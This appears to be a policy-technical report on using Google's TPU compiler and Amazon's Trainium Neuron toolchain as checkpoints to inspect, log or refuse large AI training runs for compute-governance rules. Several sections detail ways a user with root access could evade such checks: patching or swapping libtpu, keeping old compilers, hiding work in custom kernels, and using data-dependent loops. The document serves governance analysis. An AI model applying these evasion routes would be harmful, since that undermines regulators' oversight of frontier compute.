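# Vendor-Controlled Machine-Learning Compilers as a Checkpoint for AI Chip Workloads

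## What a machine-learning compiler does and what a checkpoint there would require

A machine-learning compiler translates the description of a neural network into instructions for a particular accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Examples include NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. An ordinary computer, called the host, sends the accelerator programs and data. GPUs accept code from many compilers, but TPUs and Trainium depend on their vendors' own, which makes those compilers of some interest to anyone who wants to regulate AI. Software that handles every job on a chip could, in principle, also examine, record or refuse jobs on behalf of a government or a treaty body.

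Whether it could do so in fact depends on what information reaches the compiler and on what the chip will run.

### From model code to machine code

Researchers write models in a framework, which is a Python library. The two most relevant here are PyTorch and JAX. Large models consist mostly of matrix multiplications such as `y = x @ w`. If `x` is a batch of inputs with 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns and `w` is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of the model's weights, each number in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The whole multiplication therefore takes 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 275 billion, floating-point operations (FLOP).

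JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* divides what happens next into four steps. JAX first traces the function: it runs the Python code on stand-ins that have a shape and a number type but no contents, and notes each operation. The result is a graph, in which, as Khatchadourian (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, explains, the nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and the edges are the arrays of numbers (tensors) that pass between them. JAX then "lowers" the graph into StableHLO, the input language of a compiler called XLA. StableHLO is an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the program between source code and machine code. XLA began at Google, and the OpenXLA project now develops it in the open; Amazon's cloud division credits it there as the basis of its own Trainium toolkit. In StableHLO the multiplication looks roughly like this:

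```
%0 = stablehlo.dot_general %x, %w, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
     : (tensor<8192x4096xbf16>, tensor<4096x4096xbf16>) -> tensor<8192x4096xbf16>
```

The line gives the operation, the shapes and the number format (`bf16`, a 16-bit type), but no values from `x` or `w`. JAX lets a programmer fix an argument before compilation, and its own example compiles `2 * x + y` with `x` set to 7, which leaves the constant 14 in the program. Weights and training data normally arrive after compilation. The header of the same file gives the number of partitions and replicas, and therefore the number of devices the program will use.

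The third step is compilation itself. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, XLA first improves the graph in ways that suit any chip, then passes it to a backend for the specific target, which emits machine code. Much of the work is fusion, in which the compiler merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to be written to main memory and read back. On a GPU, the backend may also replace our multiplication with a call to a ready-made library, so the machine code for the program's heaviest operation comes from that library instead of the compiler. On a TPU, the compiler translates the program into another, lower-level IR and then into the chip's own instruction bundles.

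The compiler produces an executable, the file that the chip runs. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks*, which covers the CPU and GPU versions of XLA, lists its contents: machine code, an ordered plan of the steps, a map of the memory, and often a copy of the optimised HLO (XLA's internal IR) for debugging. That copy would be useful to an inspector, but it is optional, and anyone who relied on it would need further assurance that the machine code does the same thing.

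The runtime, software on the host, handles the fourth step. It loads the executable, sets aside memory, supplies the actual `x` and `w`, and starts the chip. It can reuse the same executable any number of times.

By default, PyTorch runs eagerly, which means it executes each operation as soon as Python reaches it, without building a graph of the whole model. A programmer can get a graph by calling `torch.compile`. According to PyTorch's documentation, this captures the operations ahead of time, including those in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. If `g` is the gradient of the error with respect to `y`, the backward pass for our example computes `xᵀg` and `gwᵀ`, two more multiplications of the same size. Training therefore has three multiplications where inference (using the model without training it) has one, and a graph of the full training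 step contains all three.

Google's newer route from PyTorch to the TPU, described in *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), supports both styles. Its eager modes send operations to the chip singly or in fused groups and share a cache of compiled code, while another mode sends whole graphs through XLA. A compiler that receives the model one operation at a time has only information such as a multiplication and its tensor shapes, which gives little indication of whether a training run is under way.

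### Why a check at start-up is not enough

Accelerators already have one kind of check. When an NVIDIA H100 starts in confidential-computing mode, its security processors verify NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed report about the software that controls it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that this report holds 64 records, with cryptographic hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The fields defined in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* are similar and include the driver version, the version of the board's start-up firmware, and whether the measurements match.

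All of this answers the question of whether the chip is genuine and in a known state. It has no bearing on what the chip does for the following month. The user's programs arrive after start-up, and Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, a paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, state that the GPU runtime does not verify that the kernel it dispatches is the intended one. (A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator, such as one matrix multiplication.)

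The compiler handles these later programs while they are still easy to interpret. Our example enters the compiler as a named operation on tensors of stated size and leaves as a stream of loads, stores and arithmetic, mixed with any other operations the compiler fused with it.

### Why the rules count operations

Most laws aimed at the strongest AI models identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Capability tends to rise with training compute, regularly enough that researchers fit power laws to the relation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will take before it exists and can be tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives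 the standard practical reasons for using compute: it is detectable, since training needs buildings and a great deal of power; excludable, since states can withhold advanced chips; and quantifiable.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. In January 2025, an executive order revoked a federal reporting rule that also had a 10²⁶ threshold.

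These thresholds go out of date quickly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. By December, the former White House adviser David Sacks was putting leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A checkpoint would need a threshold that its operator can change. The more serious weakness here is that regulators take developers' compute figures on trust. Ansari examined the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of verifying those figures in any of them.

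### Inspect, log, refuse

A compiler could help with such rules in three ways, which differ a good deal in what they demand.

Inspecting a program means reading it and deciding whether it falls under a rule. If a treaty set some chips aside for inference only, the rule might be that no program on them may contain a backward pass. The compiler would search each graph for gradient multiplications like `xᵀg` and for the step that writes new weights. Software would have to do the searching because many graphs are too large to check by hand. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) sampled around 200,000 production graphs on one generation of Google's TPUs, and more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even with every fused kernel counted as one node.

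Logging means keeping a record for someone to examine later. It could support a rule like the former federal requirement to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. For each program, the compiler could store a hash, the number of devices, the date and an estimate of the operation count, which JAX already exposes to users. The log would list our multiplication at about 2.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A run consisting only of that multiplication would cross the threshold after about 360 trillion repetitions, but the compiler might have handled the program only once. A log for this rule therefore has to combine the compiler's record with the runtime's count of executions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a ledger in which AI companies enter every workload with its type, the model involved and the chip-hours used. Compiler records could help check such entries, but the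 chip-hours would have to come from another source.

A compiler refuses a program by producing no executable for it. It might, for example, refuse to compile any training program for more than 1,000 chips unless the user presents a licence. The existing proposals put this power in hardware. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a cap on how many accelerators can connect to one another, and chips that stop working without a current licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) discusses future licences that would permit only approved workloads or particular model weights. A compiler is a weaker place for this power because it can refuse to compile a program but cannot control the chip. If the user can get the same program compiled elsewhere, the refusal only delays them.

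### Four conditions

For a compiler to work as a checkpoint, four things have to hold.

1. **Every program for the chip passes through it.** A second compiler for the same chip breaks this condition, and so does an executable that someone made earlier on another machine. Kernel languages, in which engineers write kernels directly, are a murkier case. TorchTPU accepts kernels in Google's kernel language Pallas, and these still join the vendor's compilation path, but a hand-written kernel can give an inspector much less to read than a graph of named operations. The evidence here comes from vendors' manuals and from traces, in which an engineer makes the compiler write out each stage of its work.

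2. **It runs where the user cannot alter it.** As things stand this is usually false. JAX compiles inside the user's own process on the host, and the source code of XLA's CPU and GPU versions is public, so a user could delete an inspection routine and rebuild the rest. The vendor could compile on its own servers instead, or the compiler could run in a protected environment that attests to its own contents. Documents on where compilation takes place bear on this, as does research on hardware security. There is also an old theoretical question about how anyone can trust a compiler they did not build.

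3. **The chip or its runtime refuses code from elsewhere.** The usual means is a signed executable: the compiler's operator signs each file, and a load-time check rejects any file without a valid signature. It matters where that check sits. The runtime is software on the host, and whoever controls the host may be able to replace it, whereas a check in the chip's own signed firmware is harder to remove. Studies of shipped chips and working prototypes are the relevant evidence. A vendor's statement that it supports only one compiler is not, because lack of support and refusal are different things.

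4. **The information that reaches it bears on the rule.** Shapes, number types and device counts reach the compiler. The training data generally does not, nor does the user's purpose. Even the operation count is shakier than it looks: JAX warns that its cost estimate may be missing on some platforms and may change from one version, or one call, to the next. That is tolerable in a debugging aid and a poor basis for a legal duty. Experiments that try to classify workloads from compiler records can show how much the available signals are worth in ordinary use, and theory sets limits on what any program can establish about another.

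How strictly these four requirements must hold depends on what the checkpoint is for. A vendor that logs its own staff's work on its own machines can tolerate a gap or two, but a checkpoint meant to refuse workloads from a state that intends to cheat must meet all four.

### Mandatory in practice and enforced

A compiler is *mandatory in practice* when no other usable one exists, although nothing blocks code made another way. It is *enforced* when the system refuses any executable that the compiler did not produce. Discussions of closed chips easily confuse the two. In terms of the conditions above, all of a chip's workloads can pass through one compiler even though the chip would also run code produced another way.

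The weaker status may be enough for many purposes. Writing a compiler for a chip with no public instruction manual is a large job, and a start-up is unlikely to take it on just to avoid a reporting requirement. A government or leading laboratory planning a forbidden training run has more money to spend on one. The barrier depends on secrecy and skilled labour, and the labour is getting cheaper. Cano and colleagues already run swarms of AI agents that read the TPU compiler's source code, consult the reference for the chip's instruction set, find faults and draft repairs, which human maintainers then approve. An outsider would lack the source code and the reference, but it would still be rash to assume that no rival compiler will ever appear.

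Enforcement blocks substitutes for the vendor's software even when someone makes the effort to write one. The H100 currently enforces this for some of its firmware. In the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, the chip's security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware images before it launches them, so a working substitute from another author would not run. There is no comparable requirement that the user's kernels, which do the training, come from NVIDIA's compiler.

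## Google's TPU compiler: documents and traces

Google designs the TPU, writes its compiler and rents out machines that hold both. This makes the TPU the large AI chip on which a compiler checkpoint seems most likely to work today. The TPU nearly meets one requirement, that every program pass through a single compiler. It falls much further short of another, that the compiler be outside the user's control. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the chip would reject code from any other source.

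### One small function, traced to machine code

Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* follows one program all the way through the TPU compiler, on a sixth-generation chip that cost under a dollar to rent. The program, about eight lines of Python, is a toy version of attention, the operation at the centre of most language models. It multiplies a 16 by 64 input by a 64 by 64 table of weights, normalises each row, applies softmax (which turns each row into positive numbers that add up to one) and multiplies the result by a second table, of 64 by 32. Toulme set a few environment variables before starting JAX so that the compiler would write each stage of its work to a folder.

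The first file holds about 25 HLO operations and is easy to read. It gives shapes and number types and, for most operations, the name of the Python function and the source line they came from. The shapes alone are enough to calculate that the two multiplications take 196,608 FLOP. The names are weak evidence for an inspector because JAX copies them from the user's code, so a user can disguise a softmax by renaming it.

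XLA then ran 71 passes, each making a small change to the graph. The sixth replaced a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625, since division is slow on most hardware. A later group set the memory layout of each array, using tiles of 8 rows by 128 columns to match the chip's vector unit. Passes 38 and 39 fused operations together. Pass 43 merged the first multiplication with the sum of squares needed for the normalisation, so the chip would do the multiplication only once. By the end, five fused kernels had replaced the 25 operations. The compiler had also rewritten both matrix multiplications as convolutions, its standard form for them on this chip, so a tool that searched the optimised graph for `dot` operations would find none. An inspector would do better to read the graph before the passes run.

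LLO (Low Level Operators), an undocumented Google format, is the level below HLO. Its instructions correspond to particular parts of the chip, such as the matrix unit, the vector unit and the engines that copy memory. The compiler turned each of the five kernels into its own LLO program and ran 78 more passes on it.

The compiler outputs a list of bundles. The TPU has a "very long instruction word" (VLIW) design, in which the compiler packs several independent instructions into one bundle and the chip carries them out together, without checking whether they depend on each other. One bundle in the trace starts a memory copy, loads three blocks of data and does three smaller jobs. The five kernels compiled to 71, 10, 56, 65 and 48 bundles, 250 in all. A separate top-level program of 174 bundles calls them in order and fetches the second weight table while the normalisation and softmax are still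 running.

The lower stages reveal at least one fact that the HLO does not, the precision of the matrix multiplications. Every array in Toulme's HLO has a 32-bit format, but the final code multiplies matrices in 16-bit `bf16`, which runs twice as fast on the matrix unit. An inspector who read only the HLO would record the wrong precision unless they knew how the TPU back end behaves.

This trace is too limited to generalise far from. Toulme's function runs only a forward pass on one chip, and production graphs are often far larger. The trace does show that the compiler contains a readable description of the program and can write it out on request.

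### The open half and the closed half

Much of the code for the HLO part of this pipeline is public, but Google keeps LLO and everything below it closed. Toulme links to the source of the fusion pass and of the simplifier that replaced the division, which is nearly 10,000 lines long. The layout pass is only partly open.

In *How to build for TPU ?*, a GitHub thread in the XLA repository, a developer writing a machine-learning framework in Go asked how to build XLA for TPUs. The reply was that the TPU back end is not open source, so it can't be built from the repository, and that access comes through a prebuilt file called `libtpu.so`.

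libtpu lets JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow run models on Cloud TPUs and provides compilation, communication between chips, and the runtime, according to its page on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. Google publishes it only as compiled binaries, each about 137 MB in the current version. The frameworks reach it through an interface called PJRT. PyTorch's *Custom Hardware Plugins* explains that a PJRT plugin contains both an XLA compiler and a runtime for one kind of device, and that its maker may keep the source closed.

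This packaging is convenient for a checkpoint because Google could add an inspection routine to one library and cover all three frameworks. But the compiler and the runtime reach the customer in the same file, so anyone able to alter that file could disable both the inspection and the load-time check meant to back it up. An outside body would also have to rely on Google's account of what the closed half does.

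### Other languages, same compiler

Simpson (2026) writes in *Introducing TorchTPU* that, below the level of the Python framework, developers program the TPU with the XLA compiler stack. This is a more careful statement than the common claim that TPUs run code only through XLA.

Programmers have had many other routes into that stack. When Google first shipped libtpu to customers, Spiridonov (2021) invited them in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier* to write their own integrations with it, and the team behind the Julia language was already working on its second integration. The GitHub thread also mentions a front end for Elixir. These all change how a programmer describes a model, but Google's back end still generates the machine code. None of these sources describes a second compiler that produces TPU bundles by itself.

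XLA and its closed back end are therefore mandatory in practice. The lack of a public manual for LLO protects that position less than it seems to, because a competitor could learn much of what the manual would contain from the compiler's output. They could compile thousands of small programs, as Toulme did with one, and compare each source program with the bundles it produced. They would still have to work out how the printed bundles correspond to the bytes in the executable, which would be tedious.

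### Kernels written in Pallas

Hand-written kernels complicate this analysis more than foreign languages do. Programmers can write them in Pallas, an extension to JAX. JAX's *Pallas Design* describes compiling Pallas kernels through Triton for GPUs or through Mosaic for TPUs.

A Mosaic kernel enters the larger program as a custom call, which OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* defines as a way to describe an external operation to the XLA compiler. An older copy of JAX's source code on the package host Gemfury shows how this works. JAX inserts a single StableHLO operation named `tpu_custom_call` and attaches the kernel's configuration to it as a string of text. If Toulme had written the whole attention function as one Pallas kernel, the 25 operations would have shrunk to roughly this:

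```
%0 = stablehlo.custom_call @tpu_custom_call(%x, %w1, %w2) {backend_config = "..."}
     : (tensor<16x64xf32>, tensor<64x64xf32>, tensor<64x32xf32>) -> tensor<16x32xf32>
```

The graph still contains the shapes of the call's inputs and outputs, but no longer contains the multiplications, the normalisation or the softmax. The HLO passes treat the call as opaque, so they don't simplify the operations inside it or fuse them with those outside. XLA also can't divide the call's work among several chips. If someone tries, the code on Gemfury raises an error that advises dividing the work manually.

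A Pallas kernel therefore skips most of the graph compiler, but the vendor's software still translates it and can reject it. JAX's *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas* warns of "not implemented" errors and guarantees correct results only for kernels that the compiler accepts. An inspector could read the kernel during translation, but only as loads, stores and arithmetic on small tiles.

This gap is bigger than it might seem, because engineers mostly write kernels for the parts of a model that take the most time. Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* describes two TPU inference engines whose compute-intensive blocks call Pallas kernels from inside the compiled graph. Training code can swap in a kernel for attention in the same way. Some kernels also communicate directly between chips, so the graph omits that traffic too. A log of HLO operations could therefore include every operation in the graph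 and still omit a large part of the arithmetic.

One partial remedy would be to identify kernels by their hashes. Google Cloud points users to a library of prebuilt kernels called Tokamax, and a compiler could pass those and flag unfamiliar ones for closer study. But honest researchers often write new kernels, so the compiler would frequently flag legitimate work.

### PyTorch on the TPU

PyTorch's `torch.compile` function normally passes the captured graph to Inductor, PyTorch's own compiler, which could have become a second compiler for the TPU. For TorchTPU, Basile and colleagues chose Google's XLA compiler instead, partly because it has a long record on TPUs and partly because it can overlap arithmetic with communication between chips.

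PyTorch users now reach TPUs mainly through TorchTPU. Google's earlier attempt, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. According to Simpson, programmers had to mark by hand which regions to compile, and compilation was slow. PyTorch announced earlier in 2026 that TorchTPU would replace PyTorch/XLA once public, and Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open source on October 20. It is still in active development, but some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production for training and inference. Its developers have also run the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models on it.

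The evidence an inspector would get from TorchTPU depends heavily on the mode. The default, which Google Cloud calls `Strict`, dispatches operations individually. TorchTitan, a reference system for training large models, can instead capture an entire training step as one XLA program. An inspector would then find the traffic between chips in the same graph as the gradient multiplications. Google Cloud reports that its TorchTitan recipe for Qwen 3 235B, a large open model, works on up to 8,192 chips.

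Developers of large models have a good reason to use the legible mode, since it gives the compiler the most room to speed up the program. Basile and colleagues report that a mode that fuses neighbouring operations on the fly runs 50% to more than 100% faster than strict one-at-a-time dispatch. A developer who fed the chip single operations to stay hard to read and avoid a reporting rule would therefore give up a third to a half of the speed available from fusion, and presumably more compared with a whole compiled graph.

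### Who controls the machine

The harder problem for a TPU checkpoint is where the compiler runs. Until 2021, customers could reach TPUs only over a network. They set up their own virtual machines, which sent work to separate host computers attached to the chips. Customers could not have tampered with a check on those hosts, because they could only send programs to them, not edit their software.

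Spiridonov announced the change as a convenience, which it was. Customers now get root access (full administrative control) to a virtual machine on the TPU host itself, so they can run any code they like beside the chips. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* still describes this arrangement, defining a TPU instance as a Linux machine on a TPU host that has direct access to the hardware and that users can log in to remotely.

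A customer with root access can defeat any check that exists only in libtpu. They could patch the binary, which is laborious but feasible, keep an old copy from before the check existed, or replace the library altogether. PyTorch's instructions for plugin developers include an environment variable that sets which plugin file PyTorch/XLA loads, which is useful for people building new hardware but makes enforcement harder for a regulator. PyPI lists a checksum for each libtpu file, so customers can confirm that a download arrived intact, but the files carry no provenance record. Even with one, a customer with root could download one file and run another.

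A return to the old arrangement would have drawbacks. Keno Fischer, a core developer of Julia, told Spiridonov that direct access freed the team from the network connection's limited bandwidth and delay, which mattered because their models exchange data constantly with simulations on the host. But a checkpoint would only require compilation to move, so that data could stay local. The customer would send the HLO to a server under Google's control, receive a signed executable, and run it locally as many times as needed. The added delay would be trivial for a program that compiles once and runs for weeks, but would matter more in strict eager mode, at least until its cache filled up.

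Without a load-time check on the customer's side, however, the customer could carry on with the copy of libtpu they already have.

### Executables saved for later

Ordinary TPU software already separates compiling a program from running it. Google Cloud says that TorchTPU caches compiled executables across processes, hosts and job restarts, so one machine can run a program that another compiled earlier. PyTorch's documentation describes a function in the older PyTorch/XLA that sets up a persistent cache at a location the user chooses. Basile and colleagues also plan a library of precompiled kernels for standard operations, to shorten the wait before a program's first step.

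All this is good engineering, but it makes a compiler log less complete. A training job that restarts 50 times may appear in the log once, and an executable compiled before the checkpoint took effect would not appear at all. The operator could address this by putting an expiry date in each signature or tying it to a list of chips, and by having the runtime report the hash of every file it loads. These measures again depend on a runtime that the user can't replace.

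### Would the chip refuse other code?

Public material offers little evidence on whether TPU executables undergo a signature check, which is the most important question for enforcement. Google Cloud's guides to TPU machines and to PyTorch on TPUs don't mention one, and neither does PyPI's description of libtpu. This omission is only weak evidence that no check exists, because these documents are written for users and are not security specifications. Google would have no particular reason to tell customers about a check that their programs always pass.

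Toulme's trace also can't show whether the runtime or the chip verifies signatures, because every program in it came from Google's compiler. Someone could test this by changing one instruction in a cached executable in a harmless way and trying to load it. If the altered program ran, neither the runtime nor the chip would be verifying signatures. If it failed, the tester would need to find out whether it was rejected by libtpu, which the customer can replace, or by the chip, and whether the cause was a signature or just a checksum that anyone can recompute.

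Any signature check that exists today is likely to be weak, because the compiler runs on the customer's machine. To sign its output, the compiler would need either a signing key on that machine or another device to sign for it. A customer with root could try to extract the key, or could submit their own program to the device for signing. Stronger signing would require Google to take the compiler out of the customer's control.

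Google operates some TPUs under tighter control. Its Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs for features on users' devices, and uses attestation so that a device can verify the servers before sending them data. Users send requests and never get root on the host, so the service avoids the weakness of rented machines. But an attestation designed to protect privacy may reveal little about workloads. If it covered the host's software, including libtpu, it would identify the compiler. To show what the chip was running, it would also need to include the hash of each executable, updated whenever a new one was loaded.

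### A layer that already handles driver commands

In one part of Google's cloud, commands to the TPU already pass through software that can block them. The software is part of gVisor, a sandbox originally from Google that separates an application from the operating system. gVisor's *TPU Support* describes a component called tpuproxy, which receives the application's calls to the TPU driver, copies their parameters and forwards them to the host. It allows only the types of call on a fixed list. Google's managed service for containers (packaged applications) turns on tpuproxy automatically for sandboxed machines with supported TPUs, from the fourth generation to the current TPU7x. The developers report a negligible effect on performance.

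tpuproxy refuses commands by default and sits outside the application, as a load-time check would need to. But it checks the kind of command, not the program the chip is about to run. According to gVisor, nothing validates the DMA buffers, the areas of memory that the device reads and writes directly. tpuproxy would therefore let a bundle through whether or not it came from Google's compiler.

To turn tpuproxy into a checkpoint, Google would have to make it locate each executable in memory, verify its signature and prevent the application from changing the executable afterwards. This may be harder on newer chips. TPUs from the fifth generation on use VFIO, a Linux interface that lets an ordinary program control a device directly, so fewer of the program's actions need to pass through calls that a proxy can intercept. A customer with root on an ordinary TPU machine can also avoid this check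 by running without gVisor.

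## Amazon's Trainium and other closed toolchains

Amazon designs the Trainium chip and rents it out through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its software, Neuron, resembles Google's in outline, but AWS documents the steps in far more detail, which makes Trainium easier to study than the TPU. Since 2024, AWS has also given customers increasingly direct control of the chip, so Trainium is probably harder than the TPU to police through its compiler.

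### From HLO to a NEFF file

AWS's *What is the Neuron Graph Compiler (neuronx-cc)?* sets out the path. The framework traces the model and writes an HLO graph to a file. The graph compiler, neuronx-cc, compiles that graph for a particular family of machines and writes a NEFF file (short for Neuron Executable File Format). The Neuron runtime then loads the NEFF and runs it on the chip's cores. Most customers leave all this to the framework, but anyone with the software can run the compiler from a command line:

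```
neuronx-cc compile matmul.hlo --framework XLA --target trn2 --output matmul.neff
```

Wu (2026), in *Compile NEFF Executables from NKI Kernels*, goes through the steps by hand for one multiplication of two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices, which takes about 17 billion FLOP. Wu set an environment variable that makes the software save the graph and stop before running anything. One command compiled the graph, which was about 19 KB, and Wu loaded the resulting NEFF with Spike, a small runtime that never calls the compiler. Wu points out that a developer can therefore distribute a compiled program to machines that don't have the compiler.

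This clean separation would make compilation on the vendor's servers easier to arrange for Trainium than for the TPU. AWS could accept HLO files and return NEFF files, with little change to customers' tools. Checks on those servers would still not cover files compiled earlier or elsewhere, which is also true for Google.

neuronx-cc does keep a log, by default in a file called `log-neuron-cc.txt`. The customer chooses where the log goes and how much detail it contains, which is fine for debugging but no use as evidence against the customer.

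### Refusals for technical reasons

neuronx-cc already refuses programs, though only ones that it can't compile correctly. A command called `list-operators` prints the operations it supports, and a failed compilation returns an error code. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026) describes two checks in the October release. If the shapes in a graph don't fit together, the compiler now stops with an error that identifies the faulty instruction. The other check concerns hand-written kernels. Trainium software can treat two physical cores as one logical core, and compilation now fails if a kernel and the rest of the program assume different numbers of cores. Previously, such a program could compile and then produce wrong answers.

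Customers can turn off the second check by setting `NEURON_ENFORCE_NKI_LNC_CONSISTENCY=0`. That is reasonable because the check protects customers from their own mistakes, but a regulator's check could not offer such a switch.

Developers can also use NKI (the Neuron Kernel Interface, AWS's kernel language) to write operations that the compiler doesn't support yet, which AWS's *NKI FAQ* lists as a common reason to use it. If AWS removed the gradient of attention from the compiler's list of supported operations to keep some chips for inference only, a developer could write that gradient as a kernel and continue training.

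AWS can close off a way of programming its chips. Since release 2.30, in May 2026, kernels that use an old set of NKI functions no longer compile, but this only affects customers who upgrade. When AWS ends support for a product or a chip, it often advises customers who still need it to stay on an older release, as it did when it dropped the first generation of Trainium from its inference library (AWS, 2026). Old copies of neuronx-cc would therefore be as much of a problem for a checkpoint as old copies of libtpu.

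### Kernels that enter late

Before NKI, customers could program the chip only by defining a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, according to AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, a guide from the language's beta period. Every such model went through four stages of compilation:

1. The compiler improves the graph in ways that suit any hardware, for example by fusing operations.
2. It turns the graph into loops and decides how to divide each array into tiles.
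3. It replaces the contents of the loops with instructions for the specific chip.
4. It allocates memory and puts the instructions in order.

AWS released NKI in beta in September 2024 (AWS, 2024). An NKI kernel skips the first three stages, and a programmer who allocates memory by hand can also skip parts of the fourth.

Release 2.27, in December 2025, added a new compiler just for kernels, and NKI left beta the following April. According to AWS's *About the NKI Compiler*, the NKI Compiler translates each kernel separately and puts a reference to the result in the model's graph. neuronx-cc compiles the rest of the model and inserts the kernels near the end of the process, later than in earlier versions of NKI. AWS moved this step later to preserve the choices that the programmer made for speed.

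An inspector who reads the graph sees a custom call in place of the operations, much as with Pallas on the TPU. But NKI gives programmers access to the chip's individual instructions, which creates a further problem for counting FLOP.

AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* describes `nc_matmul`, a single instruction that multiplies a 128 by 128 block by a 128 by 512 block. Each execution takes 2 × 128 × 128 × 512, or about 16.8 million, FLOP, and Wu's multiplication would need 1,024 instructions of that size. If the compiler unrolls the loops, writing out every repetition separately, an inspector can count the instructions and calculate the total FLOP. But NKI also allows loops that run on the chip itself, and the number of repetitions can depend on a value that the chip reads from memory while the program runs. The compiled file then contains one copy of the instruction whether the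 chip will execute it ten times (168 million FLOP) or a million times (about 17 trillion), so nobody could work out the total from the file alone. AWS could require a declared maximum number of repetitions for each such loop, or the checkpoint could rely on hardware counters.

Kernels can also contain a large part of a model. AWS's NKI Library, a collection of ready-made kernels, includes one that runs the forward pass of several transformer layers in a single call. Others perform parts of training, such as the backward pass of the cross-entropy loss (a standard measure of a language model's error) and the optimiser step that updates the weights. A graph-level search for gradient multiplications could miss a training step assembled from these kernels.

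A checkpoint could recognise library kernels by their hashes, as with Tokamax on the TPU, but the list of hashes would need constant updating. The library had 16 documented kernels in February 2026, and AWS announced 81 more between April and October. AWS also encourages developers to modify library kernels, which changes their hashes. The checkpoint also couldn't treat every custom call as suspicious, because the compiler itself adds NKI kernels to ordinary models, often without the developer noticing.

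An inspector could do better by reading each program in two places. HLO best shows the named operations and the traffic between chips. The compiler's back end, which carries out the fourth stage, best shows what kernels contain, because on the documented path it generates the instructions for both kernels and ordinary operations. A useful log entry might include a hash of the HLO, a hash of each kernel and a count of matrix instructions, and flag any loop without a fixed length. AWS controls both places, so it could build this on its own.

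The graph may become less informative as customers move to TorchNeuron, AWS's new PyTorch software, which entered public beta in October 2026. It replaces PyTorch/XLA and can run operations one at a time or through `torch.compile`. AWS recommends the one-at-a-time mode for research and debugging and `torch.compile` for production, so most large training runs should still produce graphs.

### Is the NKI Compiler open source?

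AWS has described the NKI Compiler as open source since December 2025, but its documents are inconsistent about whether outsiders can get the code. This matters for a checkpoint because public source code would let outsiders verify an inspection routine in the compiler, but would also let users build a copy of the compiler without that routine.

The first announcement, on December 2, 2025, called the compiler open source. Three weeks later, AWS (2025) listed the "open source NKI Compiler" as a private beta. A trade-press article from the same month, *AWS to Open Source SDK for Optimizing AI Processor Performance*, reported that AWS would release NKI under an open-source licence starting in the first quarter of 2026. AWS's product page for Neuron now lists the NKI Compiler among components "available today fully open-sourced", and according to the main NKI guide, the code is on GitHub.

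Neither is easy to reconcile with AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*. Its current version, which includes software first released in September 2026, lists seven public repositories. The NKI Compiler isn't among them, and an earlier version omits it too. This alone isn't conclusive, because the list covers repositories that accept contributions and also omits the Neuron driver, which is listed as open source on the product page.

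Stronger evidence comes from *NKIPy KernelGen*, a proposed addition to an AWS project on GitHub. It requires the NKI compiler, which developers build from a repository named `private-nki-staging`, according to its instructions. Most likely, the source code is on GitHub, where AWS staff and perhaps some partners can read it, but AWS has not made it public, though it could do so quickly.

The NKI Compiler produces an intermediate representation, which neuronx-cc's back end turns into machine instructions. AWS doesn't list neuronx-cc as open source anywhere in these documents. Even if AWS published the NKI Compiler's source code, a user who removed an inspection routine from it would still have to send the output through the closed back end.

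### What the runtime will load

A NEFF file is simple to open. AWS's *Work with NEFF Files* describes it as a header followed by a tarball, a common format that bundles many files into one. AWS's `neuron-packager` tool unpacks it.

Loading a NEFF is also straightforward. According to AWS's documentation, the calling program passes the runtime's `nrt_load` function the NEFF as a block of bytes, its size and the cores to use. The runtime's *Developer Guide* explains how outsiders can build their own machine-learning frameworks on the runtime's functions, and AWS's *nrtpy model API* describes a Python class that loads a NEFF and runs it.

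None of this documentation mentions a signature, but here too that is weak evidence that none exists, because the header could contain an undocumented one. The test suggested for the TPU, altering one instruction in an executable and trying to load it, would be much easier on Trainium because AWS supplies the tool that unpacks the file.

According to the October 2026 release notes, a future version of the runtime will reject models that contain a certain type of memory-copy instruction, and customers will have to recompile them. The runtime would then be rejecting executables based on the instructions they contain, which is technically close to what a regulator would need.

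As on the TPU, however, the customer controls this software. AWS tells customers in its notes to upgrade the runtime and the driver themselves, so they can presumably also choose not to. If the source of the driver, which sits between the runtime and the chip, is open, as AWS states, a customer could remove a check from it too. AWS owns the machines it rents out, so it could add a check below the level where customers now work.

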